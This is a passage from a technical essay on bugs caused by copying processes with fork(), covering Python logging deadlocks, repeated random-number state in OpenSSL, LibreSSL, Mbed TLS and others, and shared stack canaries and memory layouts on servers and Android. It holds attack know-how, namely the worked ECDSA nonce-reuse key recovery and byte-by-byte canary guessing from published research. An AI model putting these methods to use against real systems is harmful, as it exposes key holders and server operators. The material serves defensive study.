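Python adopted this method for logging in 2018. Python's *Hold logging locks across fork()* acknowledged that a lock inside a C library, such as the one malloc uses to reserve memory, could still cause trouble. In April 2019, a developer of libreswan, a program for secure network connections, reported that its test system had begun to hang. His comparison of three Fedora Python packages gave good evidence that the fix was to blame. A 3.7.0 package without the fix worked, and so did a 3.7.1 package from which Fedora had removed it, but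 a 3.7.2 package that included it eventually hung.

Smith replied that taking the locks before a fork "is always the safe thing to do". Two days later the developer found the cause. Libreswan had a log handler (an object that writes messages to some destination) that passed messages to other handlers, each with its own lock. A thread writing a message held the first handler's lock and waited for the lock of a second handler. The thread about to fork had taken the second lock and was waiting for the first. Neither could continue, so the parent hung before creating a child.

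To avoid this, every thread must take the locks in the same order. Smith (2019) explained that the logging module couldn't determine the order, because it didn't keep track of which handlers were inside others. He later wrote that the 2018 fix "introduced an alternate form of deadlock" in programs that had avoided deadlock by luck until then. Python's *Reinit logging.Handler locks on fork()* replaced that fix. The child now resets the handlers' locks after the fork, so the parent doesn't have to take them. Smith answered the objection that the child might now find data in an undefined state by saying that Python code has no such state. This means the child won't read random memory, but it could still read a half-finished change.

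Fork handlers that release locks in the child also violate the POSIX standard. Since 1996, POSIX has allowed the child of a multithreaded program to call only functions that are safe in a signal handler until it calls exec, and the functions that take and release locks are not among them. In *Concerns regarding deprecation of "fork()" with alive threads*, a participant quoted IBM's z/OS manual on this problem. He had written a library that relied on such handlers and had believed it was safe. Smith told him that no Python library could be safe, because the interpreter itself needs functions that POSIX doesn't allow at that point. In practice such programs often work on Linux, because glibc, the usual C library there, makes more functions safe after a fork than POSIX requires.

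### Python stops forking by default

In December 2022, Python's *Warn from os.fork() if other threads exist* added a warning, released in version 3.12, that the child may deadlock. It appears when a program forks while Python can detect other threads. According to the documentation, the developers wanted to inform programmers of "a design problem", since mixing threads and os.fork() had never been safe, even in code that seemed to work. They had also planned to warn everyone who relied on forking as the default in multiprocessing, but withdrew that warning because it appeared too often.

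The default itself changed in version 3.14, which came out on 7 October 2025. Python's *multiprocessing* documentation describes three ways to start a worker:

- "fork" copies the whole parent. It was the default on Linux until 3.14.
- "spawn" starts a fresh Python interpreter and passes it only what the worker needs. It is slower, but it has long been the default on Windows, which has no fork(), and became the default on macOS in version 3.8, because Apple's system libraries may start threads.
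- "forkserver" starts a separate server process, which forks a new worker each time the parent requests one. The server normally has only one thread, so no other thread can be holding a lock when it forks. This is the new default on Linux.

The stated reason for choosing forkserver was to keep most of the speed of forking while avoiding the problems with threads. The protection is incomplete because a module preloaded into the server may start threads there.

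Antoine Pitrou, another Python developer, had warned that a change would break existing programs. With fork, a worker can use any object in the parent's memory. With the other methods, Python has to convert the worker's function and input into bytes and rebuild them in the worker, which it can't do for every kind of object. The maintainers of PyPy, another version of Python, found several projects that failed for this reason under spawn. But they had also seen fork hang while compiling a single file. Supporters of the change argued that a program that stops with an error message is easier to repair than one that freezes at random, which seems right. Programs that need fork can still request it.

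Python had already made the descriptors it opens non-inheritable by default in version 3.4, released in 2014, following a design proposal called PEP 446. Before that, a server could start a helper program that unintentionally kept the server's listening socket open. If the server then closed the socket and tried to listen on the same network port again, the attempt failed because the port was still in use. Programmers now have to specify which descriptors a helper should receive.

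On Unix, this protection takes effect only at exec, because it uses the FD_CLOEXEC flag. A Python web server that opens a database connection and then forks its workers still gives all of them the same socket. The newer FD_CLOFORK flag would close it at the fork, but Linux doesn't have that flag. Workers started with spawn are protected because each one runs a fresh interpreter.

### A copied record without the other party

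Shared connections and orphaned locks go wrong for the same reason. fork() correctly copies the parent's record of a relationship, such as "the next reply is mine" or "thread A will release this lock", but it doesn't copy the other party. The database server still has one connection, with no indication that two processes are now reading its replies, and thread A exists only in the parent. A call to forkall() could supply the missing thread, but not a second server. A copied agent's context can also contain such records, for example that it is logged in to a website or that another agent will send it a result.

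## Random numbers repeated in cryptographic libraries

A random number generator is held entirely in the process's own memory, so fork() copies all of it, and the parent and child then draw the same numbers. Cryptographic libraries use such numbers as keys and nonces, which protect very little if another process has the same ones. Programmers reported this fault in Ruby in 2011, and in March 2026 developers were still fixing a version of it in Mbed TLS, an encryption library often used in small devices.

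### Why mixing in the process ID failed

Many programs use the OpenSSL library for encryption and get random bytes from it by calling RAND_bytes(). At the first call, the library seeds its generator by filling the internal state with unpredictable data from the kernel. Each draw then changes the state. A process that makes its first call after a fork therefore seeds its own generator, but if the parent made the first call before the fork, every child starts from the parent's state.

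OpenSSL's developers had anticipated part of this problem. Before version 1.1.1, RAND_bytes() mixed the current process ID into the calculation, so a parent with the ID 400 and a child with the ID 401 got different bytes from the same state. But a process ID is unique only among processes that exist at the same time. On many Linux systems, the IDs run up to 32,768, after which the kernel starts again and reuses those of finished processes.

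Suppose a server whose generator is in state S forks a child with the ID 401. The child draws f(S, 401) as a secret and exits. About 32,000 processes later, the server forks another child that also gets the ID 401. If the server has not used its own generator in the meantime, the generator is still in state S, so the new child draws f(S, 401) too.

*The Android SecureRandom incident*, a 2013 blog post by one of Ruby's developers, examines OpenSSL's code line by line and finds that only the process ID reliably differed between children. The post also explains why the fault was easy to miss. A short test program printed repeated bytes on a laptop running Linux Mint but not on a desktop running Fedora. Fedora used OpenSSL's official code, which also mixed in whatever data was already in the memory where the caller wanted the random bytes. Debian had removed the line that did this, and Mint got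 its OpenSSL from Debian through Ubuntu. When the developer filled the memory with zeros before each call, the official version repeated its bytes too.

### Ruby, PostgreSQL and Android

Eric Wong reported the Ruby fault on 15 April 2011 in *SecureRandom + OpenSSL may repeat with fork*. His test script draws four random bytes to make OpenSSL seed its generator, then forks a child that prints its process ID and four more bytes. The script keeps forking until another child gets the same ID, and that child prints the same four bytes. Yui Naruse, a Ruby developer, replied that Ruby's function only passed on what OpenSSL produced.

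Wong also wrote to OpenSSL's mailing list. According to the Ruby developer's post, OpenSSL's developers didn't want to solve the problem inside the library because they wanted it to depend as little as possible on the operating system. They also argued that fork() might not be the only way to copy a process. They recommended that programs mix in something unique after every fork, and Ruby's patch does this. It stores the process ID, and when the ID changes, it mixes in the time to the microsecond and the old and new IDs. An attacker may be able to guess these values, but that is tolerable as long as the rest of the state is secret, because the values only have to make the two states different.

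PostgreSQL had the same problem in 2013. The database server forks a child for each session, and if an administrator had turned on encrypted connections, the server seeded OpenSSL's generator before forking. Sessions that used encryption were largely protected, but unencrypted ones could pass repeated values to pgcrypto, PostgreSQL's add-on for cryptography. According to Tom Lane's *Reset OpenSSL randomness state in each postmaster child process*, most systems had only about 32,000 distinct random sequences across all sessions, so someone with database access might guess the results of "secure" operations in another person's session. Lane's fix clears the generator in every child, which makes OpenSSL seed it again.

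A better-known failure came in August 2013, when attackers exploited weak random numbers in Bitcoin applications on Android. The evidence that forking caused it is incomplete, though it often appears in lists of fork bugs. Android Developers Blog's *Some SecureRandom Thoughts* (2013) blamed "improper initialization" of the generator and did not mention forking. Outsiders noticed that Android starts its applications by forking a preloaded process called zygote. Patrick Pelletier wrote on an OpenSSL mailing list that Nikolay Elenkov had built a program that reproduced the recycled-ID fault on Android, but that Google had given no official answer.

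Elenkov's program shows that forking could make Android applications repeat random numbers, but whether it did so in the Bitcoin attacks remains unproven. Google's patch makes each application mix the time, its process ID and 1,024 bytes from the kernel into the generator. That would fix a badly seeded generator as well as a copied one, so the patch doesn't show which fault was responsible. The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2013-7373*, lists the 2011 discussion of recycled process IDs among its references, but that does not establish the cause either. Google credited three Korean researchers with reporting the faulty initialisation. *Practical effect of the predictability of android openSSL PRNG* describes how an attacker could reconstruct the generator's initial state in Android applications, which is a different attack from waiting for a process ID to repeat.

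By January 2014, the OpenSSL wiki page *Random fork-safety* listed 11 discussions of the fault in various projects and said that people kept "rediscovering" it. The page still maintained that OpenSSL could not fix the problem.

### How a repeated nonce reveals a signing key

The worst result of a repeated random number is probably the exposure of a private signing key. In DSA and ECDSA, two widely used digital signature methods, the signer uses a private key d to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Each signature also needs a new secret number k, called a nonce.

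The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer calculates r from k and public values, so the same k always gives the same r. If z is a number derived from the message by a hash function, which condenses data of any length to a fixed size, then

s = (z + r·d)/k mod n,

where n is a public prime number. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. Dividing by k means finding the number that gives z + r·d when multiplied by k, again counting only remainders.

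Suppose the owner signs two messages, with hashes z1 and z2, and uses the same k for both. Multiplying each equation by k gives

s1·k = z1 + r·d and s2·k = z2 + r·d.

The term r·d is the same in both, so it disappears when an attacker subtracts one equation from the other. This leaves k·(s1 − s2) = z1 − z2, and therefore

k = (z1 − z2)/(s1 − s2) mod n.

The attacker then puts k into the first equation and solves it for the private key:

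d = (s1·k − z1)/r mod n.

Suppose n = 101, d = 37 and k = 17, and this k gives r = 53. The owner signs a message with z1 = 10. The sum z1 + r·d is 1,971, which leaves a remainder of 52 when divided by 101. Since 17 × 9 = 153 leaves the same remainder, s1 is 9. For a second message with z2 = 25, the same calculation gives s2 = 99.

The attacker sees r = 53 in both signatures and concludes that k was the same. The formula gives k = (10 − 25)/(9 − 99) = −15/−90 = 1/6. Since 6 × 17 = 102, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, k is 17. Then s1·k − z1 = 153 − 10 = 143, which leaves 42. The private key d is 42/53, which equals 37 because 53 × 37 = 1,961 also leaves 42.

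Real values of n are far too large for anyone to try every possible key, but this calculation is still quick. Once the attacker has d, they can sign anything in the owner's name. The attack works only if the two copies sign different messages. If they sign the same message with the same k, the signatures are identical and the formula for k becomes 0/0.

### stunnel and an attack that failed

stunnel is a program that adds TLS encryption to the connections of other software. Some builds of it forked a child for every incoming connection, and each child used the server's private key to sign part of the opening exchange. Adamantiadis and Trojnara, in *Private key leak via weak OpenSSL PRNG handling with FORK threading*, described how a remote attacker might collect two signatures with the same nonce and calculate the key. The flaw received the number CVE-2014-0016 in the public catalogue of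 security faults. An attack required all of the following:

- stunnel had a version number from 2.00 to 4.56.
- It handled each connection in a forked child. Versions before 3.0 always did so, and later ones did if the person building the program, or the automatic configuration, chose that mode.
- The server had a DSA or ECDSA certificate.
- OpenSSL was older than version 0.9.8j, or ran in FIPS mode, which uses a separate module built to a US government standard.

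The two children also had to receive the same process ID within one second, because OpenSSL mixed in the time in whole seconds at the start of each connection. That is difficult on a system that assigns IDs in order, because it must go through all the other numbers before repeating one. Aris Adamantiadis suggested in *OpenSSL and LibreSSL PRNG, what's different?*, on his blog 0xbadc0de.be, that OpenBSD was more exposed because it assigns IDs at random. A commenter on another blog, writing as one of OpenBSD's developers, said that OpenBSD does not reuse an ID quickly, which would make a repeat less likely.

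Adamantiadis wrote a program to carry out the attack. It could detect when two children had the same generator state, but it never recovered a key from stock OpenSSL. OpenSSL's signing function mixed the digest (the hash of the message) into the generator just before it chose the nonce k. The children were signing different messages, so they got different nonces even when everything else matched. The digest isn't secret, but the attacker couldn't calculate k from it without the rest of the state.

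OpenSSL's FIPS module did not mix in the digest, although its newer versions used a high-resolution timer that would usually give the child processes different random numbers. The advisory rated the flaw 2.6 out of 10 for severity and told users to upgrade to stunnel 4.57 or rebuild the program in a different mode.

### LibreSSL and the test its developers called contrived

OpenBSD's developers began LibreSSL in April 2014 as a cleaned-up replacement for OpenSSL. Its random number generator checked the process ID, much as PostgreSQL's developers had discussed doing for libpq, and reseeded itself completely if the ID had changed. This was safer than OpenSSL's method because two children of the same server would both reseed even if they had the same ID as each other, since that ID differed from the server's.

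The comparison fails only if a process has the same ID as the one stored with its inherited state. A child can't have its parent's ID, but a grandchild can have its grandparent's if the grandparent has exited. In July 2014, Andrew Ayer showed this in *LibreSSL's PRNG is Unsafe on Linux* with a program that kept forking from its own forks until one got the original ID.

| Step | Current ID | Stored ID | Result |
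|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent draws its first bytes | 2728 | 2728 | The library seeds the generator |
| Grandparent forks, draws again and exits | 2728 | 2728 | It gets bytes starting f5093dc4 |
| Child forks without drawing any bytes | Another number | 2728 | No check takes place |
| Grandchild draws bytes | 2728 | 2728 | The IDs match, and it also gets bytes starting f5093dc4 |

With LibreSSL, Ayer's program printed the same 32 bytes for the grandparent and grandchild. With OpenSSL the bytes differed, because the program called RAND_poll(), which makes OpenSSL reseed its generator. LibreSSL still had a function of that name, but its developers had emptied it, so calling it did nothing.

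Threatpost's *'Overblown' LibreSSL PRNG Vulnerability Patched* quotes Bob Beck, one of the developers, who said that the fault was real but minor and only affected "the author's contrived test program". Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's founder, said that no software forked in that way. flak's *wrapping pids for fun and profit*, by another OpenBSD developer, explains the conditions for the fault. The grandparent must use the generator before and after it forks, then exit. The child must fork after that without using the generator itself. The kernel must also reuse the grandparent's ID, which it can't do while that ID still identifies a group of running processes. A program that moves itself into the background often forks twice, but its grandparent makes no significant use of random numbers. In a web server that forks its workers in advance, the grandparent doesn't exit.

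For similar reasons, Rich Felker (2014) doubted in *CVE request* that the fault deserved a CVE number. He added that forking without calling exec was already risky in other ways.

Ayer conceded to Threatpost that his program was unusually structured. But he argued that nobody could check every program that used OpenSSL, and that attackers had often created conditions that developers thought impractical. He added that LibreSSL was supposed to be a drop-in replacement, so a program that was safe with OpenSSL should have remained safe. The developers were probably right that few real programs were at risk. Ayer's last argument still holds, because programs that followed OpenSSL's advice to call RAND_poll() lost the protection it gave them, without warning, under LibreSSL.

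The underlying disagreement was about who should reseed the generator. LibreSSL's developers didn't want to leave it to each program. A commenter on Ayer's post had searched the source code of Debian and OpenBSD packages and found only five programs that used RAND_poll() safely, while about ten others didn't properly check whether the call had succeeded. That is good evidence that most programmers will forget to reseed or do it badly. Ayer also wanted automatic protection, but he wanted to keep a manual call for cases the automatic method missed.

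LibreSSL 2.0.2 came out within days and used a fork handler to reseed the generator in the child process. Ayer called this a big improvement but noted that a program could bypass the handler by creating the child with clone, a lower-level Linux call. LibreSSL's developers also adopted the program Beck had called contrived, and DragonFly BSD's copy of the library includes it as a test of whether the generator is fork-safe.

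Adamantiadis found a more serious weakness when he tried his stunnel attack on LibreSSL 2.0.1. He altered stunnel so that every process appeared to have the ID 31337, which prevented LibreSSL from detecting a fork. This time he could extract the private key, because LibreSSL's developers had also removed the step that mixed in the message digest. This was a laboratory test, and a server's child processes would ordinarily have had different IDs from the server. But it showed that the digest had been protecting OpenSSL's users when the random number generator failed. Adamantiadis still thought LibreSSL's original fault was less serious than it looked, since OpenSSL had handled forks worse for years with few complaints.

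### The same fault in newer libraries

OpenSSL's developers rewrote their random number generator for version 1.1.1 and announced that it would be fork-safe. It used a fork handler to count forks. According to OpenSSL's *drbg*, the message that accompanied the later repair, the handler was originally on by default, but the developers had to change this for other reasons, so it then protected only programs that explicitly asked for it. NVD's *CVE-2019-1549*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, says that a high-precision timer made it much less likely, though still possible, that the parent and child processes would have identical states. Version 1.1.1d replaced the handler with a comparison of process IDs, and the developers added a test that checks whether the child reseeds.

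In rand, the usual random number library for Rust, the fork handler worked but took effect too late. The library calculated numbers in batches and, after a fork, reseeded only when it needed a new batch, so the parent and all its children first used up the same stored numbers. *ReseedingRng fork handling is ~~broken~~ not as expected* (thomcc, 2023) describes a test program in which a parent and five children all drew the value 2907c1d06b61f595 after forking. thomcc had met the problem in a PostgreSQL extension, where both the server and its children generated identifiers.

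One of rand's maintainers replied that the library was documented only to reseed "soon", after at most fifteen 32-bit numbers. But the developers had since enlarged the batch to 64 numbers for speed. Discarding the stored batch in the child would have prevented the repeats, but the maintainer thought checking for a fork at every call would slow the library down. The developers removed the fork protection in May 2024.

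wolfSSL, another encryption library, had trouble with the same function as LibreSSL. It offers a set of functions with OpenSSL's names so that existing programs can switch to it. wolfSSL's *Vulnerability Disclosure* for CVE-2025-7394 reports that its RAND_poll() didn't work as expected, so a parent and child could draw identical bytes even if the program called it after the fork. The flaw affected programs that used the compatibility functions, called RAND_bytes() themselves and forked. wolfSSL's own TLS code was safe because it used separate generators. Version 5.8.2 corrected the function and also made the generator reseed automatically after a fork, since the developers thought many programmers did not know that they had to call RAND_poll().

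Mbed TLS's *PSA random generator cloning* (2026) rates CVE-2026-25835 as high in severity. The fault affected Mbed TLS versions 2.18.0 to 3.6.5 and 4.0.0, and a related library, TF-PSA-Crypto. Programs had no function for reseeding the main generator, so even careful programmers had trouble protecting their programs. The advisory describes how an attacker could connect to one copy of a program, receive a random number that the protocol makes public, and use it to work out a secret key in another copy.

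The repaired versions add functions for reseeding and also reseed automatically when the process ID changes. Reseeding mixes in the process ID, the time and fresh data from the kernel. The process ID and time matter on devices whose only source of unpredictable data is a stored seed file, because a parent and child that both reseed from that file would otherwise move to the same new state. The parent could still predict the child's numbers.

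This method has the same gap that Ayer found in LibreSSL 12 years earlier. Mbed TLS's *Random generator state cloning* warns that a grandchild can have the same ID as the original process if the child between them never used the generator. The guide also describes a newer case, in which Linux gives a group of processes its own set of IDs, as containers do. A child moved into such a group may have the ID 1 there, just as its parent did outside. Programmers concerned about such cases have to reseed the generator themselves.

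### Which remedies depend on detecting the fork

| Remedy | Must the program or library detect the fork? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mix the process ID into the output | No | Two children of one parent have the same ID at different times |
| Compare process IDs and reseed | Yes | A descendant has the ID stored with the generator |
| Reseed in a fork handler | Yes | The program creates the child in a way that skips handlers |
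| Keep a marker in memory that the kernel wipes on fork | Yes | The kernel is too old, or someone copies the process without forking it |
| Get fresh data from the kernel every time | No | The copy includes the kernel's own generator |
| Derive the nonce from the message | No | The program needs random numbers for something other than a signature |

Checking the process ID at every use also takes time. Some systems cached the ID instead of getting it from the kernel each time, but then the library might compare against an outdated number. Fork handlers avoid the repeated check, but a library can't rely on them because a program may create children through a function that doesn't run them. The newer POSIX call _Fork(), for example, skips them by design.

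Linux 4.14, released in November 2017, introduced a more dependable method. A library can mark part of its memory with the option MADV_WIPEONFORK, and the kernel then fills that memory with zeros in the child. *madvise.2* (2017), the Linux manual text for the option, suggests using it for random seeds and cryptographic secrets. For example, a library can store the number 1 in a marked page and check it before each draw. After a fork, the number is still 1 in the parent but 0 in the child, so the child's library reseeds and sets it back to 1. This also works for Ayer's grandchild, whatever its process ID, because the kernel wipes the child's copy of the page at each fork. If the library keeps its whole state in the marked memory, it must treat a state of all zeros as unseeded, or every child would start from the same state.

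Rik van Riel, who wrote Linux's WIPEONFORK option, argued in *mm,fork* (2017) that programs could not reasonably reinitialise every library by hand, because each library has its own internal state and different versions need different treatment. An older option, MADV_DONTFORK, removed the memory from the child, so the child crashed if it tried to read it. In *WIPEONFORK in Linux 4.14* (2017), Colm MacCárthaigh recommended the new option for cryptographic libraries because it also works when a program calls clone directly. OpenBSD had offered the same protection through the minherit call since version 5.6, and according to man.bsd.lv, FreeBSD added it in version 12.0.

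A library that gets its random bytes directly from the kernel every time doesn't have to detect that it has been copied. The kernel's generator is outside the process, so fork() doesn't copy it, and two identical children that request bytes receive different ones. Mbed TLS can get similar protection by mixing fresh data into its own generator before every request. Mbed TLS's *Group psa_rng* confirms that a copied state is safe in this mode, but the mode is off by default and doesn't work on a device whose only source of randomness is a stored seed.

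BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, used to request random data from the kernel at every call, which can slow a program down. It stopped doing so on systems where it could detect forks through wiped memory. BoringSSL's *Harden against fork via MADV_WIPEONFORK* says this might weaken its protection when someone copies a whole virtual machine, because no process inside the machine has called fork().

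A signer can avoid random numbers by calculating the nonce k as a hash of the private key and the message. Adamantiadis quotes the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who traced the idea to proposals by George Barwood and John Wigley in early 1997. An attacker can't guess k without the key, and different messages give different nonces. Two forked copies that sign the same message produce the same signature, which reveals nothing new. Bernstein also considered hashing the key with a count of the messages signed so far. That would work for a single process, but fork() copies the count too, so a parent and child could each sign a different message as number 59 and reveal the key.

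Adamantiadis preferred to hash random data together with the key and the message, so that the signature would stay safe if the generator failed. An OpenBSD developer objected in the comments that adding known data to truly unpredictable data achieves nothing, and that the effort should go into building excellent generators. That is true while the generator works, but an otherwise excellent generator can still repeat itself after a fork. The failed attack on stunnel had shown how much the message could protect the signature in that case. However, the method can't replace a generator for other purposes. Two copies that each need a new encryption key have no message to derive it from, so they still need different random numbers.

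## Secrets shared by every child of one parent

Reseeding a random number generator after a fork changes only the numbers drawn from then on. If the parent chose a secret before the fork, every child still has that secret. Two such secrets, the stack canary and the random memory layout, protect programs against attacks on their memory.

When one function calls another, the processor stores a return address on the stack, which marks where to continue afterwards. Suppose a faulty program reads 200 bytes from the network into a space meant for 100. The extra bytes can overwrite the return address, and whoever sent them may then control what the program does next. To catch this, the compiler places a random number, called the canary, between the data and the return address. The program checks the canary before the function returns and stops if the number has changed.

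The second secret is where things are in memory. Modern systems don't run data as code, so an attacker usually has to reuse code already in the program, which requires knowing its address. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes that address hard to find by loading code and data at random locations.

A program gets a new canary and a new layout when it starts through exec. A forked child keeps its parent's canary and layout because its stack already contains the old canary and its memory contains many addresses based on the old layout.

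### Guessing against one child after another

*Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) studied servers that replace a crashed worker so that one bad request doesn't take the site down. If the parent forks the replacement without calling exec, the new worker has the same canary as the crashed one. A wrong guess therefore only crashes a worker, and the attacker can keep guessing at the same number.

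On 64-bit Linux the canary is eight bytes long. Chromium (2021), the open-source browser project behind Chrome, sets the first byte to zero in its code for renewing canaries, because functions that handle text treat a zero as the end of the text. The other seven bytes can each take 256 values, which gives 2⁵⁶ combinations. Guessing all seven together takes about half that many tries on average, or 2⁵⁵ (36 million billion). At 1,000 tries a second, this would take more than a million years.

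But some memory faults let an attacker guess the canary one byte at a time, by overwriting a single byte and leaving the rest intact. Whether the worker crashes then depends on that byte alone. Finding one byte takes 128.5 tries on average, so finding seven takes about 900, or less than a second at the same speed.

| Situation | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| All children have the same canary, and the attacker must guess seven bytes together | 2⁵⁵, about 36,000,000,000,000,000 |
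| All children have the same canary, and the attacker can test each byte separately | 7 × 128.5, about 900 |
| Every child has a new canary | 2⁵⁶, about 72,000,000,000,000,000 |

A longer canary would hardly help. Another byte would multiply the first number by 256 but add only about 128 to the second.

*DynaGuard* (Petsios, 2015) traces this weakness to a 2006 conference talk by Ben Hawkes. Bittau and colleagues extended the attack to the addresses stored next to the canary, which reveal the memory layout. They estimated that finding the layout on 64-bit Linux would take about 134 million tries by plain guessing and 640 with their method.

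They tested the whole attack on the web server nginx and the database MySQL with the encryption library yaSSL, both of which had real, known faults, and on a small server that a colleague had written and whose code they had not seen. They took control of each server in under 4,000 requests, which took at most 20 minutes.

The method requires a simple, existing memory fault and a way for the attacker to tell whether a worker has crashed. It can also fail if a load balancer spreads the requests over several machines, because workers on different machines don't descend from the same parent.

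The canary's seven random bytes are enough to protect a single process because a wrong guess ends the process and destroys the secret. But when thousands of identical processes share a canary, an attacker can guess once against each, and seven bytes are too few if every failure reveals something about the secret. Restoring an agent many times from one checkpoint can also give an attacker repeated tries against the same state.

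### One leak that exposes every app

On Android, an attacker may not need to guess addresses, because every app is forked from Zygote, a process that loads the common libraries when the phone starts. *From Zygote to Morula* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2014) showed that all running apps therefore had the same addresses for 27 megabytes of library code. Restarting an app didn't change them, because the new process was forked from the same Zygote.

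An attacker on other systems usually needs two faults in the same program to get past ASLR, one that reveals an address and another that lets them use it. Attackers rarely find both together. When apps share a layout, the first fault can be in one app and the second in another. A malicious app that the user has installed doesn't need the first fault, since it can read the addresses in its own memory.

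Suppose a phone runs 50 apps, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing its layout. The chance that a particular app's layout becomes known is 1% if every app has its own, but about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) if they all share one.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated attacks on real apps, including the Chrome browser and the media player VLC. They knew of no public case of criminals doing the same.

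Android has since added two more secrets that Zygote's children share. Android 11 made Scudo the default memory allocator, the part of the system that hands out memory to programs. Scudo uses a secret key to sign its records and a secret starting value to randomise where it places data. Researchers explained in an article published by USENIX, a computing research association, that forked apps inherit both, so a malicious app can read the key in its own memory and forge another app's signatures. They used this to attack Android's system server, a process with far more privileges than an ordinary app.

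### Giving each child its own secret

When every child has a new canary, an attacker can no longer find the bytes one by one. If the attacker finds the first byte of one child's canary but guesses the second wrongly, that child dies and the next one has a new first byte. The attacker must therefore guess all seven bytes correctly in the same child, which has a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁶. This takes 2⁵⁶ attempts on average, twice as many as guessing all of a fixed canary at once, because a wrong guess no longer rules anything out.

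The simplest way to renew both secrets is to call exec after the fork. Bittau and colleagues recommended this and stressed that each child needs its own random values. If a server calls exec once and then forks ten workers, the workers still share a canary and a layout.

Many programs fork to give new processes a head start, and calling exec gives that up. Lee and colleagues measured the loss on a Galaxy Nexus, a phone with one gigabyte of memory. They also built Morula, a replacement for Zygote that calls exec while the phone is idle and keeps the prepared processes waiting, each to become a single app. The last column of the table gives the average number of tries an attacker needs to find an address in one app after learning the matching address in another.

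| How the phone starts an app | Average launch time | Extra memory per app | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork from Zygote | 0.82 seconds | None | 1 |
| Fork, then exec at launch | 4.34 seconds | Similar to Morula | 19,373 |
| Morula | About the same as Zygote | 13.7 megabytes | 18,360 |

About 18,000 tries is far fewer than 2⁵⁵, partly because the attacker in this test already knew roughly where to look. But each wrong try may crash the app, and a phone's user would probably notice long before the thousandth crash.

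Morula removes the delay but still uses extra memory. Forked apps share their unchanged pages through copy-on-write. After exec, each process has to write its own addresses into some of its library pages, so the system can't share those pages. Each process also needs its own copy of the data that Zygote would have prepared. At 13.7 megabytes each, 20 running apps use an extra 274 megabytes, more than a quarter of that phone's memory.

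The first version of Morula also added 29 seconds to the phone's startup time. Lee and colleagues removed this delay by no longer preloading 2,541 common components, of which an average app used only 122, and by giving a fresh layout only to apps that contained their own machine code. The second measure leaves the other apps with a shared layout, so the researchers recommended it only for phones too weak to protect every app.

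A program can also renew the canary without exec, which takes almost no time or memory. But functions already running when the canary changes still have the old one on the stack, so when one returns, its check fails and the program stops, even though nobody has attacked it. Petsios's DynaGuard solves this by also updating the old canaries that the child inherited. Bittau and colleagues suggested setting a new canary before the server handles each request and restoring the old one afterwards.

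A new canary doesn't help if the fault lets an attacker skip over it, as the one in yaSSL did. Replacing the canary also leaves the memory layout unchanged. Changing the layout of a running process is much harder, because the program has to correct every stored address that points to something moved. Bittau and colleagues built a prototype that moved a program's code and corrected the addresses as the program used them.

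Another defence is to make the server wait before it replaces a crashed worker. grsecurity, a set of security patches for Linux, proposed 30 seconds. One version of Bittau and colleagues' nginx attack needed 1,000 requests, so the delay would stretch it to about eight hours. That might give an administrator time to notice, but perhaps not overnight on a small site. The delay also gives anyone who can crash a worker an easy way to keep the site offline.

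### Servers and Android since 2014

Bittau and colleagues listed Apache, nginx and Samba among the servers that restarted their workers after a crash. Whether a restarted worker gets a new canary depends on how the server restarts it. On Linux, a service manager such as systemd starts the whole program afresh, so it gets new secrets. Workers that Passenger forks from its preloader have the same canary and memory layout unless something renews them, as do workers from Python's forkserver. Python workers started with spawn each get their own. On Windows, a restarted program gets a new canary, but Bittau and colleagues noted that Windows 8.1 moved its system libraries only when the computer restarted.

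Chromium forks some of its processes on Linux too, and it has a function that can set a new canary in the child. The function does nothing unless the C library is glibc.

Sources disagree about whether Android apps still share a canary. The USENIX article and the *Usage guide* for GrapheneOS, a version of Android with stronger security, say they do. But a note in the Android Open Source Project's source code says Zygote must change the canary in every new process. The note adds that no function between Zygote's start and the fork may use a canary, but that the compiler can add one anyway.

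Copies of the code kept by other makers of Android versions show how this came about. In September 2020, a developer added a function for renewing the canary, according to AICP's change log. OmniROM's *Revert "Reset stack guard after fork from Zygote"* records that developers withdrew a change that used it. The code published by the e Foundation includes the call again and skips it only on engineering builds, which developers use for testing. Android Open Source Project's *Skip resetting the stack protector on eng builds* explains that extra functions on those builds could fail the check. The code is better evidence than the two general descriptions, so ordinary builds of recent Android versions probably do renew the canary.

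Synacktiv, a security company, describes standard Android apps as having the preloaded libraries at identical addresses. According to GrapheneOS, the shared values stay the same until the phone restarts. They also harm privacy, because Zygote, the parent process of Android apps, serves all the user profiles on a phone. Apps in two separate profiles can compare these values and find out that they are on the same device.

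GrapheneOS uses exec for new apps by default. It says this adds about 200 milliseconds to launch time on the most powerful phones, and only for apps that don't already have a process in the background. That is far less than the 3.52 seconds that Lee and colleagues measured, though on different phones. Android replaced the software that runs its apps, which probably explains part of the difference. Copperhead, which developed another hardened Android, wrote at the time of Android 5 that the new software had greatly shortened start-up without Zygote.

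The method still causes practical problems. In June 2026, GrapheneOS developer muhomorr proposed a new version in *replace the exec spawning implementation*. It forks Zygote, immediately uses exec to start a fresh Zygote, and repeats the original instructions there. This version runs more of the standard code, so more apps work with it. However, some apps contain a component that checks for tampering, and GrapheneOS's *Compatibility regressions with anti-tampering SDKs used by apps are resolved* reports that one such component rejected an internal file-system number above 900. The new method had raised that number, so the developers removed the unnecessary step that raised it. Users can also turn exec off for a single app.

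Standard Android is adding more ways to fork. Since API level 29, an app can have its own Zygote, which loads what several of the app's processes need and then forks them. Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design* lists faster starts and more shared memory as the benefits. muhomorr considers this kind of sharing "fundamentally incompatible" with exec. Android 17 also includes a "native zygote" for lightweight browser processes, which was not yet switched on when GrapheneOS (2026) described it. GrapheneOS's developers will have to adapt their exec method to it as well.

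## Virtual machines resumed more than once from one snapshot

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own memory, disk and operating system. The program that runs it, the hypervisor, can save all of this in a snapshot and later start any number of machines from that snapshot. Each one continues from the instruction the original had reached when the hypervisor took the snapshot. Cloud companies do this because a program that takes up to a minute to load can resume in milliseconds.

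The copying happens outside the virtual machine, and no program inside requests it, so most of the signs a program can use to detect a fork are missing.

| Sign or safeguard | After fork() | After a snapshot is resumed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Return value | 0 in the child | None, because no program made a call |
| Process ID | New in the child | The same in every copy |
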